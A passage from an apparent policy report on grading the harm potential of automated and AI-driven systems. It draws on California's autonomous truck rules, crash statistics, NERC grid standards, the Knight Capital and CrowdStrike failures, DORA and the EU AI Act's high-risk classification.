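The example masses and speeds in the table show that the required miles rise with energy, but in large steps. A delivery van rated at 10,001 pounds needs ten times as many miles as one rated at 10,000, although the two are practically the same vehicle. The heavier van also needs as many miles as a truck with eight times its energy. Any threshold creates some unfairness of this kind, but adding another between the van and the truck would reduce it.

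Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must test its heavy-duty trucks for 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one before deploying them driverless. At least 100,000 miles of each phase must be in California. For cars, each phase is 50,000 miles. A company that already has permission to test without a driver and wants to expand its operations needs another 25,000 miles for cars or 250,000 for trucks.

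The state also bars autonomous vehicles from carrying hazardous materials that require warning placards, bulk liquids that require a special tank endorsement, or oversize loads that need a permit. Household movers may not use them either. Heavy-duty vehicles may not carry passengers, apart from company staff, business partners and outside validators during tests and demonstrations. Small buses may also carry passengers, but only if they weigh less than 14,001 pounds, have no more than 15 seats, and run in partnership with a public body or a university.

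Driverless heavy trucks may use only routes that are legal for their size and weight. They must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless those roads are on a direct route between places such as freight hubs, warehouses and fuel stations. If police send a truck on a detour, the company may not rely only on an ordinary map app to choose the new route, because such apps don't show which roads can take a heavy truck. The company may use an alternative route for safety, but not to save delivery time.

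The rule keeps trucks from cutting through neighbourhoods, but its broad exception for direct routes still lets them drive near people. The exception includes "other non-residential facilities", which seems to cover a supermarket next to a school. Even at 25 mph, a loaded truck carries about 2.2 MJ of kinetic energy, three times as much as a car on a freeway.

Regardless of a vehicle's weight, companies testing it must show that they can pay $5 million in damages. They must also have a plan for dealing with police and firefighters.

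### The regulator's reasons

In its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV gives practical reasons for requiring ten times the mileage for trucks, rather than citing the greater harm a truck can do. It took the 50,000 miles for cars from the records of companies that had won permission to test without drivers. It based the 500,000 miles for trucks on how far companies had driven their test fleets in other states, and added that trucks generally travel longer routes at higher speeds. Low-speed vehicles need fewer miles because their routes are more limited.

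The department mentions size only once in its explanation, when it says that 100,000 miles in California are enough "due to the size and speed" of heavy trucks. It doesn't explain how it got from size and speed to that number, and it gives no calculation of crash severity for any of the figures.

Its other main argument concerns the roads. Robotaxis work in dense cities such as San Francisco, and the DMV considers those streets too complex for miles driven elsewhere to be a substitute. Truck companies can count miles from other states because a freeway in Texas may be similar to one in California. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says that conditions are comparable if they are alike in features such as road type, speed, lane use, climate and signs. This is a sensible way to judge whether test evidence transfers, but it concerns how hard the driving is, and therefore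 the probability of a crash rather than its severity.

The slow-road rule has a similar basis. The department cites the complexity of residential streets, school zones and city centres, not the weight of the trucks. It originally wanted companies to submit every route, but dropped the idea after they objected that the lists would be a burden to maintain.

The DMV excludes these loads for different reasons. Oversize loads need support vehicles and sometimes traffic control. Household movers and passenger carriers are excluded because they fall outside a permit system that includes regular inspections of a company's terminals. The ban on placarded materials comes closest to a rating of harm potential, since a fuel or chemical spill can make a crash far worse. The first draft of the ban was broader and might have kept household cleaning products off autonomous trucks. The DMV narrowed it after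 comments and says it may revisit the exclusions as the technology improves.

The mileage figures are not unreasonable, since they rank vehicles in roughly the same order as energy would. But figures based on what companies have already driven tend to follow the industry's progress, and they offer little guidance on the next platform. A regulator setting a figure for autonomous cranes, for example, would have no fleet records to base it on.

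### What the test miles can prove

The mileage requirement is far too low to test the risk of deaths. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, an average human driver would be expected to cause or suffer 0.006 deaths in 500,000 miles. A fleet could easily pass the test without killing anyone and still be much worse than human drivers.

Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn), which gives the following results for 500,000 miles:

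| Death rate compared with the US average | Chance of no deaths in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|
| The same | 99.4% |
| 10 times as high | 94% |
| 100 times as high | 55% |
| 500 times as high | 5% |

Even software a hundred times as deadly as the average driver would pass more than half the time. With 95% confidence, a clean record rules out only death rates more than 500 times the average. Over the 50,000 miles required for cars, it rules out only rates more than 5,000 times the average.

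Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives the number of miles needed to show that a system is no worse than average. Then rn = 3.0, so n is about 250 million miles without a death. A hundred trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year would need 25 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the mileage calculation well known in 2016, using a lower death rate that gave 275 million miles. Comparing the software with trucks' record of about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles would shorten the test to about 180 million miles, which still isn't practical.

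Less serious events are more informative because they happen more often. US police recorded about 6.1 million crashes in 2023, or 1.9 per million miles, so an average driver would have about one crash in 500,000 miles. Showing that a system crashes no more often than average would take about 1.6 million miles without a crash. California requires a million miles before a driverless truck can go into service, which is of the same order of magnitude.

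Regulators can learn something within the required distance from events that happen even more often, such as hard braking and system failures. California now collects data on both. It no longer asks for a count of every time someone switches off the driving system, because many of those were routine or precautionary. The new measures are probably better, but they help predict deaths only if vehicles with fewer hard stops also have fewer fatal crashes, which is plausible but hard to check before the crashes happen.

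The miles in the first phase also undercount crashes, because a safety driver takes over when something goes wrong and prevents many that the software would have caused. The company has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation. If it changes the software along the way, the early miles were driven by a version it no longer uses. California at least requires companies to report the software version in each test vehicle.

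Large fleets can eventually produce strong safety statistics. Waymo's robotaxis passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, about five years after the company opened its driverless service to the public. Much of the evidence therefore has to come after deployment, when a regulator can limit the damage by controlling how fast the fleet grows. California's new rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed and operating weather when public safety requires it. For trucks, those powers probably matter more than whether the threshold is 500,000 or 600,000 miles.

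The DMV acknowledges that mileage alone is not enough. It calls the figures minimum thresholds and says it will judge each application as a whole.

### What the safety case adds

California relies on a *safety case* to address what can't be measured by miles driven. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. A company must describe its safety case even when it first applies to test with a driver. The safety case has to cover malfunctions, mistakes by a system that is working as designed, AI safety, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. Its required elements include the intended use, the likely hazards, test results, maintenance, and how the company investigates crashes.

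Such an argument can account for stopping distance, which mileage alone does not measure. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 65 mph stops in about 60 metres. A loaded truck braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 84 metres, even before counting the software's reaction time. A model that reliably recognises stopped traffic at 70 metres can therefore stop the car in time but not the truck. The model and its error rate on a test set of images are the same in both cases, so finding the problem requires an argument about the particular vehicle.

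Engineers can then test that claim directly. They can place an obstacle on a closed track, repeat the test at night and in rain, and simulate combinations too dangerous to stage. The DMV could learn more about how a vehicle responds to stopped traffic from a few hundred well-chosen tests than from 500,000 uneventful miles.

But a safety case's value depends on the quality of its evidence and on the person who reads it. California requires companies to describe their evidence but not to submit all of it, because it considers the full evidence too technical and bulky. There is no single standard for autonomous driving systems, so companies state which standards and methods they used. The DMV may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. After companies said it was unclear what counted as a material change, the DMV dropped a proposal requiring them to submit a revised safety case within ten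 business days of one. A company can therefore change its software a good deal before anyone outside sees a revised case, unless the DMV asks for one or the change requires a new application.

The definition of a safety case is also the same for trucks and cars. It would be better to require stronger evidence as harm potential rises, for example by making outside review compulsory for heavy trucks. ISO 26262 already does something like this within a vehicle, since its stricter levels require more independent checking.

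### The Teamsters' lawsuit and the first permits

Teamsters California, which represents truck drivers, sued over the rules on 5 August 2026. *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (CBS News, 2026) names the DMV as the defendant, while *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the suit covers several state agencies. The union says the rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, 2026) and claims that the state enacted them improperly (KFI AM 640, *California Sued By Teamsters Over Self-Driving Truck Rules*, 2026).

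Days later, the DMV issued the first permits for testing heavy trucks to Aurora and Kodiak. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the trucks are on the road while the union seeks to have the rules repealed. Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, also lists both companies among the first approved. Under the new rules, a company starts testing with a driver in the seat, so these permits did not put driverless trucks on California's freeways. The suit was still pending in late August.

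Kodiak had welcomed the rules when the state adopted them, saying they provided regulatory clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The sharpest public criticism of the suit came from the R Street Institute, a think tank, whose *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the union's course obstructionist and points to its history of adapting to new technology.

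The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Clear rules and a good safety record would not address a driver's fear of losing a job, and job losses have no bearing on whether the trucks can stop in time. A rating of harm potential should not include job losses, because a perfectly safe truck that replaced many drivers could then score worse than a dangerous one that replaced none. Lawmakers can address employment separately, through retraining, taxes or a slower introduction. The union's claim about procedure does bear on the rating, because a court can strike down even a well-designed rating if the agency lacked the authority to adopt it or skipped a required step.

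If the union wins, the old ban could return. The ban is also a very cautious platform rule, but it would prevent companies from gathering evidence in the state about whether the trucks are safe, and it would treat a delivery van the same as a loaded tractor-trailer.

### A finer scale from drone regulation

Drone regulators use a more finely graded method. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by an international group of aviation authorities and used in Europe, rates the danger to people on the ground based on a drone's size, maximum speed and the number of people below. Version 2.5 has five size and speed bands and seven levels of population density, starting with ground the operator controls.

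A drone up to 3 metres across that flies at no more than 35 metres per second has an initial ground risk class of 5 over an area with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, and 7 over an area with up to 50,000. Each tenfold rise in density usually adds one class, as does each step up in size and speed. A larger drone over farmland can therefore have the same class as a smaller one over a suburb.

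SORA then lets the operator lower the class with safeguards, such as a parachute or a flight plan that avoids crowds, if there is enough evidence that they work. Dam regulators don't allow such reductions. To limit abuse, SORA requires the initial class to be recorded before any reduction, and it requires better evidence for larger reductions. The final ground class and the risk of hitting other aircraft together determine how strict the remaining requirements are.

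California already uses the same three factors for road vehicles, but in separate rules. The weight threshold is 10,001 pounds, the speed rule covers vehicles that can't exceed 25 mph, and the rules account for the people nearby mainly through the limits on slow local roads. A table that combined these factors could rank a delivery van on a quiet highway below a loaded truck on the same road, and rank the truck higher still if its route passed a school. The DMV could also use the table to justify its mileage figures and apply the same reasoning to new kinds of vehicle.

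Counting the people at risk would be harder for trucks than for drones. A drone operator can use a population map and fly around a town, but a truck shares the road with most of the people it could hit. Their number depends on traffic, and a freeway that is almost empty at 3 a.m. may be jammed at 8 a.m. A good rating for trucks would therefore have to include their hours of operation, which California already asks companies to state.

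## Rating a networked platform: power grids, markets and shared services

A fault in a grid control room, a trading system or a cloud service can harm people hundreds of miles away who have never heard of the company that runs it. Regulators therefore rate these platforms by how much depends on them rather than by mass and speed, as they might for a truck, which can hit only what is on or near the road.

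### What replaces mass and speed

The harm from a network failure depends on how many people rely on the service, how fast the failure spreads, whether people can switch to a substitute, and whether many users of the same product fail together.

A rough measure of harm that accounts for both dependence and substitutes is the number of people affected multiplied by the hours they go without the service. Suppose a fault in a grid control room cuts off power to 2 million people for 8 hours, which is 16 million person-hours. A fault in a payment app stops 20 million people from paying, but they all find a card or cash within 15 minutes, so the loss is at most 5 million person-hours. By this measure, the app fault does less than a third as much harm even though it affects ten times as many people. The real gap is probably wider, since an hour without heating is worse than an hour without a payment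 app.

How quickly a failure causes harm determines whether anyone can step in. Utilities use AI for jobs as different as forecasting demand and managing the trees near power lines, according to Utility Dive (2026). If tree-management software misses a stretch of forest, the utility may have months to notice before a branch hits a line, but software that opens circuit breakers can cut power to a city before anyone can intervene.

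Whether users will fail together is the hardest of these to rate, because an inspector can't discover it by visiting one site.

### The North American grid standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Under NERC's *CIP-002-8*, utilities sort the computer systems that control the grid into high, medium and low impact, based on what their loss, compromise or misuse could do. A utility rates its own systems and must review the ratings at least every 15 months. The standard applies to an AI system that controls the grid just as it does to any other program. (The EU AI Act also has a category for critical infrastructure, but without a scale of this kind.)

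The main cut-offs use megawatts (MW) of power and kilovolts (kV) of line voltage:

| Impact | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| High | Control centres that coordinate reliability across a region, whatever their size; control centres that balance 3,000 MW or more of generation; control centres that run certain large plants or substations |
| Medium | Systems that could disrupt 1,500 MW at one power plant within 15 minutes; transmission facilities at 500 kV or more; substations at 200–499 kV that connect to at least three others and score more than 3,000 points; systems that automatically disconnect 300 MW or more of demand; smaller control centres that balance 1,500 MW or score more than 6,000 points |
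| Low | All other control systems that the standard covers |

Each power line of 200–299 kV counts for 700 points, and each line of 300–499 kV counts for 1,300. A substation with four 230 kV lines therefore scores 2,800 and is low impact, while a fifth line would bring it to 3,500 and make it medium impact. Lower-voltage lines also count towards a control centre's score, but for fewer points.

NERC's definitions tell utilities to ignore redundancy when they decide whether a system could harm the grid, much as dam regulators ignore safeguards.

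The 15-minute test is the most useful part of the standard for rating AI. Take a power plant with three 600 MW units, each with its own controls. All three sets of controls are low impact because none can disrupt 1,500 MW on its own. If the owner then installs one program that adjusts all three units, that program is medium impact, however simple it is, because one error in it can affect the plant's full 1,800 MW.

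The same test leaves out slow failures. Inaccurate forecasts from a model can mislead planners for a week and contribute to a shortage without disrupting anything within 15 minutes. Leaving out such failures is sensible only if staff still check the forecasts.

NERC supported the 6,000-point line with a field test. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) describes how a NERC team studied 22 companies under a range of power-flow scenarios and found no effect on the wider grid serious enough to justify a medium rating. This is a better basis than California had for its mileage figures, because the team looked at consequences. Because some of the companies were above the line and some below it, the test suggests that 6,000 is cautious but doesn't rule out a higher line, such as 8,000.

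FERC approved the standard in March 2026 and tied its start date to that of an earlier revision. The *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, gives 1 July 2028 as the start date for that set of revisions. Until then, utilities can use an older version, which has most of the same cut-offs but no points test for control centres.

### Knight Capital: simple software with market access

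In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of an error in an ordinary trading program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

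In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff e-mails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

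When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it, so it kept sending orders after filling the customers' requests. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to a control that could stop the orders.

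The engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion.

A capability test would not have helped a regulator here, because the fault was a reused flag and a missing counter. Market share would also have been misleading. The router normally handled about 1% of trading in listed US shares, but that morning Knight made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks as their prices moved by more than 10%. The router was dangerous because it was allowed to send orders at machine speed with no overall limit.

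A cap on that permission would have reduced the harm potential. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. If a separate system had cut off the router at $100 million in positions, a 7% loss would have been about $7 million. As with a truck's speed limiter, such a cap should lower the rating only if the software can't override it.

Knight was already subject to a market access rule, and its staff had concluded that the company complied. They listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

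Knight itself bore most of the $460 million loss. Other traders got worse prices than they should have, though some got better ones, so the harm to the public was less than that figure.

### CrowdStrike: one supplier, many victims

On 19 July 2024, an error at the security company CrowdStrike stopped computers at thousands of organisations at once. CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors Windows computers for attacks and regularly receives small files that describe new threats. One of these files made the program try to read a twenty-first piece of data when it had only twenty, so it read past the end of its memory and crashed Windows.

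CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then about 8.5 million devices had crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file didn't repair the crashed devices. Many crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to fix them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

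The outage was more serious than the figure of 1% suggests, because the machines belonged to organisations such as airlines and hospitals, on which many people depend. A backup computer was no use if it ran the same program. A regulator who rated each hospital separately might have judged every one correctly and still missed the chance that they would all lose their computers on the same morning.

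### A thousand sites with one flaw

Suppose a thousand small power sites each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about ten will fail. Now suppose they all run the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it shuts them all down together. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year all thousand fail. The average is still ten failures a year, and each site still has a 1% chance of failing.

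We also assume the grid has enough reserve power to cover the loss of 25 sites. The table adds an intermediate case, in which a shared flaw accounts for only a tenth of each site's risk.

| How the sites fail | Average failures a year | Chance that more than 25 fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | About 1 in 60,000 | Practically zero |
| A tenth of the risk is shared | 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
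| All of the risk is shared | 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

With a fully shared flaw, the reserves are about 600 times as likely to run out as they would be if the sites failed independently. The average harm also differs, even though the average number of failures is the same, because the reserves can cover ten failures with almost no damage, while a thousand cause a blackout. An inspector who visited each site would record the same 1% failure rate in all three cases.

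The intermediate case is probably the most realistic, and even there, nearly all the risk of a blackout comes from the shared flaw. Making each site individually more reliable would hardly reduce that risk.

This suggests rating the group as well as the site. A 20 MW site is far below NERC's 1,500 MW cut-off, but a thousand such sites together produce 20,000 MW. That total is the most that a flaw could affect at once. A flaw that appears only in unusual conditions may affect a few sites on one day and a few on another, unless a storm or heatwave creates those conditions everywhere at the same time.

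One remedy is to use different models at different sites, which works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two suppliers are therefore better than one, but a regulator shouldn't treat them as independent. Updating a few sites at a time also helps, since a bad update then reaches only those sites before someone notices, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that was in the model from the start.

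### How regulators count dependence across sites

Grid regulators recognize this weakness in rating sites separately. In *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), FERC notes that most control systems are low impact and that a coordinated attack on many of them could do much greater harm. It therefore approved new controls for low-impact systems, which will require utilities to check the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. Tammer Haddad, a member of the public, objected that detecting an intruder is not enough if nobody has to respond. FERC declined to add a duty to respond, partly because utilities must already have incident response plans.

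These controls keep intruders out, but they wouldn't stop a legitimate supplier's flawed model, because its updates would arrive through an approved connection with a valid login and no malicious traffic.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to finance since January 2025, focuses on the supplier instead. The EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a technology company as critical and then oversee it directly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out the criteria. Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 2*, an online copy of one provision, describes two measures of reach, each with a 10% cut-off: the share of financial firms of a given type that use the supplier for critical or important functions, and those firms' share of the assets held by all firms of that type.

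A supplier must pass both tests. For example, a supplier that serves 50 of a country's 200 small insurers reaches 25% of the firms, but it doesn't qualify if those 50 hold only 2% of the assets. Supervisors also consider whether systemically important institutions use the supplier and how hard the supplier would be to replace. According to Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 1*, a supplier has to meet all the initial criteria before supervisors go on to a fuller assessment.

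DORA's criteria cover dependence, substitutes and shared suppliers. They are well suited to AI because they apply regardless of how a product works. A supplier of a simple fraud filter would face the same tests as a supplier of a frontier model.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated for stricter duties, including yearly risk assessments and outside audits. The Commission can adjust the threshold if the population changes substantially. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, but the stricter duties can apply only if the service also counts as an online platform or search engine.

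A user count is easy to publish and leaves little room for dispute. It works reasonably well when the harm comes from what people see on a screen, but badly for infrastructure. A grid control room may have thirty users and two million people who depend on them. The CrowdStrike outage affected 8.5 million devices worldwide, which is also well below a threshold of 45 million.

### What authorities know about dependence on AI suppliers

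On 18 November 2025 the three European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers under DORA, using registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list has 19 companies (HSF Kramer, *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*), including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). Some of the listed companies sell AI models through their cloud services, but none mainly develops general-purpose models.

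Seyfferth (2026), in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, reports that European supervisors expect AI companies to come under direct DORA oversight. But designation may give supervisors little control over an American company. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report such doubts about cloud providers, even though some of the providers' EU subsidiaries are on the list.

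The best measurement so far covers technology failures in general. Third parties caused a third of the failures covered by the first annual DORA report, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. This is strong evidence that suppliers matter, but it doesn't show how many of the failures involved AI or how many hit several banks at once.

There is less evidence on AI itself. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided about a third of the AI uses that UK financial firms reported, and the three most commonly named model suppliers accounted for 44% of the mentions. These figures show concentration, but they are two years old and don't measure how much a bank would lose if a supplier failed. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest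 economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data. Bank rules on model risk don't fill the gap because they mainly address each bank's models separately.

Infrastructure authorities have even less information to work with. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that the strictest protections cover a smaller share of the grid than they did ten years ago, because so much new equipment is low impact or outside the standards. In scoring each risk's impact, NERC considered whether the damage could grow through shared technology or suppliers. But the roadmap describes the method as qualitative and advises readers to treat the scores as broad categories. For rare or new risks, NERC staff relied on comparable past events or cautious assumptions.

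The roadmap also drew on a survey of the industry. In July, Texas RE (2026), NERC's regional body for Texas, presented the ranking, which placed a compromise of cloud services 8th, weak security at low-impact sites 12th and attacks on AI tools 18th. The ranking reflects opinions about attacks and doesn't measure how likely a shared model is to fail by accident.

Regulators have started to look more closely. NERC's roadmap recommends giving high priority to a project on cloud suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes an idea for a parallel set of security standards for cloud and other outside services. In September 2026, Utility Dive reported that New York regulators were auditing utilities' use of AI and had cited the risk of a "growing dependency".

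Concentration among technology suppliers is well established, and AI suppliers are probably concentrated too, though this is poorly measured. Any estimate of the chance that one faulty model will disable many banks or power companies at once is still conjecture. The CrowdStrike outage showed that a shared supplier can cause such a failure, but it can't be used to estimate how often an AI model would.

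Better records would close part of this gap cheaply. Financial firms in the EU already list their technology contracts, and a grid regulator could similarly require utilities to record which model and version runs at each site. The regulator could then add up the megawatts that depend on one model, as NERC already does for the units at one plant. It still wouldn't know how likely a shared flaw is, but it would know how much power would be lost if one appeared.

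## Sorting systems by use: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly sorts systems by *intended purpose*, the use a provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider classifies a system by comparing that purpose with the Act's lists of uses. Grid regulators in North America instead rate a control system by how much power it could disrupt.

The provider first checks whether the Act bans the use. It then asks whether the system is a safety component of a regulated product, and after that whether the use is on a list of high-risk ones, to which there are some exceptions. Systems that get through all of this may still have transparency duties, and most have almost none. (The Act's rules for general-purpose models, with their compute threshold, are separate.)

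The most detailed guide to these steps is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, after the Act's February deadline. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably start from them. The Commission took comments until 23 July, and in September its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), still described the text as a draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

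### Prohibited uses

Article 5 bans a short list of uses, including building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons. The bans would not normally apply to software for a power network, a hiring tool or a driving system, but they would apply to an employer's tool that also judged the mood of staff from their voices.

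*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, adding two bans that took effect on 2 December. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and the other covers those that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system for either purpose, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A company could therefore be in breach even if it advertises its image generator for making greeting cards.

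This second test depends on what the system can do and how well its safeguards work, which is unusual in a law based on stated purposes. It is probably the right choice here because almost any capable image model could cause this harm and hardly any company would admit to intending it.

### Safety components of regulated products

A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The products covered include toys, lifts, medical devices and vehicles. Second, the product law must require an outside body to check the product before it goes on sale.

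A component can qualify as a safety component either because its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger or because a fault in it would endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety purpose, but the software still counts if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that only sets heating times around a family's habits doesn't count, because a fault would only leave the family cold or with a higher bill. Most smart thermostats are outside the high-risk tier for the same reason.

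Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows *harmonised standards*, which are technical standards the EU has formally recognised. Under the draft, taking this option doesn't change the system's class. A toymaker that checks its own product still has a high-risk system if the AI in the toy is a safety component.

The July amendment changed the definition of a safety component less than its preamble might suggest. The preamble excludes systems that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience. But the new wording of the definition only clarifies that a component has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The definition still covers components whose failure would be dangerous, so the gas appliance software still qualifies. The Commission had already interpreted the definition this way in its May draft.

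### Trucks, cars and machinery

Driving software is a safety component. The Commission says that even lane assistance can be one, since it could steer the car into another vehicle. Vehicles also need official approval before they go on sale. The same driving software would therefore be high-risk under Article 6(1) in both a freight truck and a robotaxi.

But the label has little effect on either vehicle. The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply in full only to products in Section A of Annex I. Vehicles are in Section B, along with aircraft and trains. For these products, the Act's main effect is that EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they next write rules for the sector.

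Manufacturers instead follow *type-approval* law. Before a company can sell a model of vehicle, a national authority has to approve the design and check that the company can build every vehicle to match it. Since 2022 the EU has had specific approval rules for fully automated driving systems. Type-approval law sorts vehicles by size. Cars with up to eight passenger seats are in category M1, while goods vehicles over 12 tonnes are in N3, and the two have different braking rules. Waabi's truck and robotaxi would therefore be in different categories under type-approval law but in the same class under the AI Act.

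So if a freight company used AI to assign routes based on how each driver behaves, that system would be subject to all of the Act's high-risk duties. Oddly, the software driving the company's trucks would be subject to almost none of them. Strict rules would still apply to the trucks, but someone who looked only at the Act's tiers could easily miss those rules.

The July amendment moved machinery, which includes cranes, from Section A to Section B. The European Union said it did this because the AI Act overlapped with the existing machinery law. The Commission must now write matching AI requirements into that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. If the Commission finishes on time, a crane maker's duties may not change much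 in substance. The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where other product laws already protect people well enough that some of the AI Act's duties can be reduced.

### Listed uses and the power network

A system that isn't part of a regulated product can still be high-risk under Article 6(2), if its intended purpose is on the list in Annex III. The list covers particular uses in eight areas:

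- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

A use that is not on the list is not high-risk under this article, however much harm it might do. The Commission can add uses without new legislation and must review the list every year. A use stays on the list even if a human makes the final decision.

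Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. In the European Commission's narrow reading, a national government must have designated the operator as critical under a separate EU directive. The software must also directly protect the physical infrastructure, for instance by detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop.

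In the control room of a designated grid operator, a program that disconnects an overloaded power line before the line is damaged would be high-risk, because its job is to protect the network. A program that forecasts electricity demand would not be high-risk, because other systems handle safety.

The third program predicts imbalances between supply and demand every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that errors in such forecasts could affect grid stability and lead to problems with the electricity supply. The Commission still leaves the program out of the high-risk tier because it sees no direct link between the software and the harm.

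The draft is stricter about products. Software that makes lift doors close efficiently can be a safety component, even if safety isn't its purpose, because a fault could injure someone. Control-room software qualifies only if a fault would be dangerous and the software also has a protective purpose. The Act's preamble gives some support for this requirement, describing safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but that it doesn't need in order to work. But this means that software that runs the grid can be outside the tier even though software that protects the grid is inside. A regulator concerned with harm potential would want to cover both, and might well rate the software that runs the grid higher.

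The draft also tells providers to consider whether a backup system would prevent the damage, whereas NERC tells utilities to ignore redundancy at this stage. A provider could be wrong about a backup, as Knight Capital was about its trading controls. If the provider then classified the system as low-risk, it would have no duty to have the backup examined.

Requiring designation also creates a practical problem, because governments may keep the names of critical operators confidential. A provider has to classify its software before selling it, but may not know whether a customer has been designated. The Commission says the provider can meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or the customer can demand compliance with them in the contract without giving a reason.

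### The exception and the hiring tool

A tool that ranks job applicants is on the list in Annex III. The recruiter may be free to ignore the ranking, but the tool still influences who gets an interview. Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system is meant to do only one of the following:

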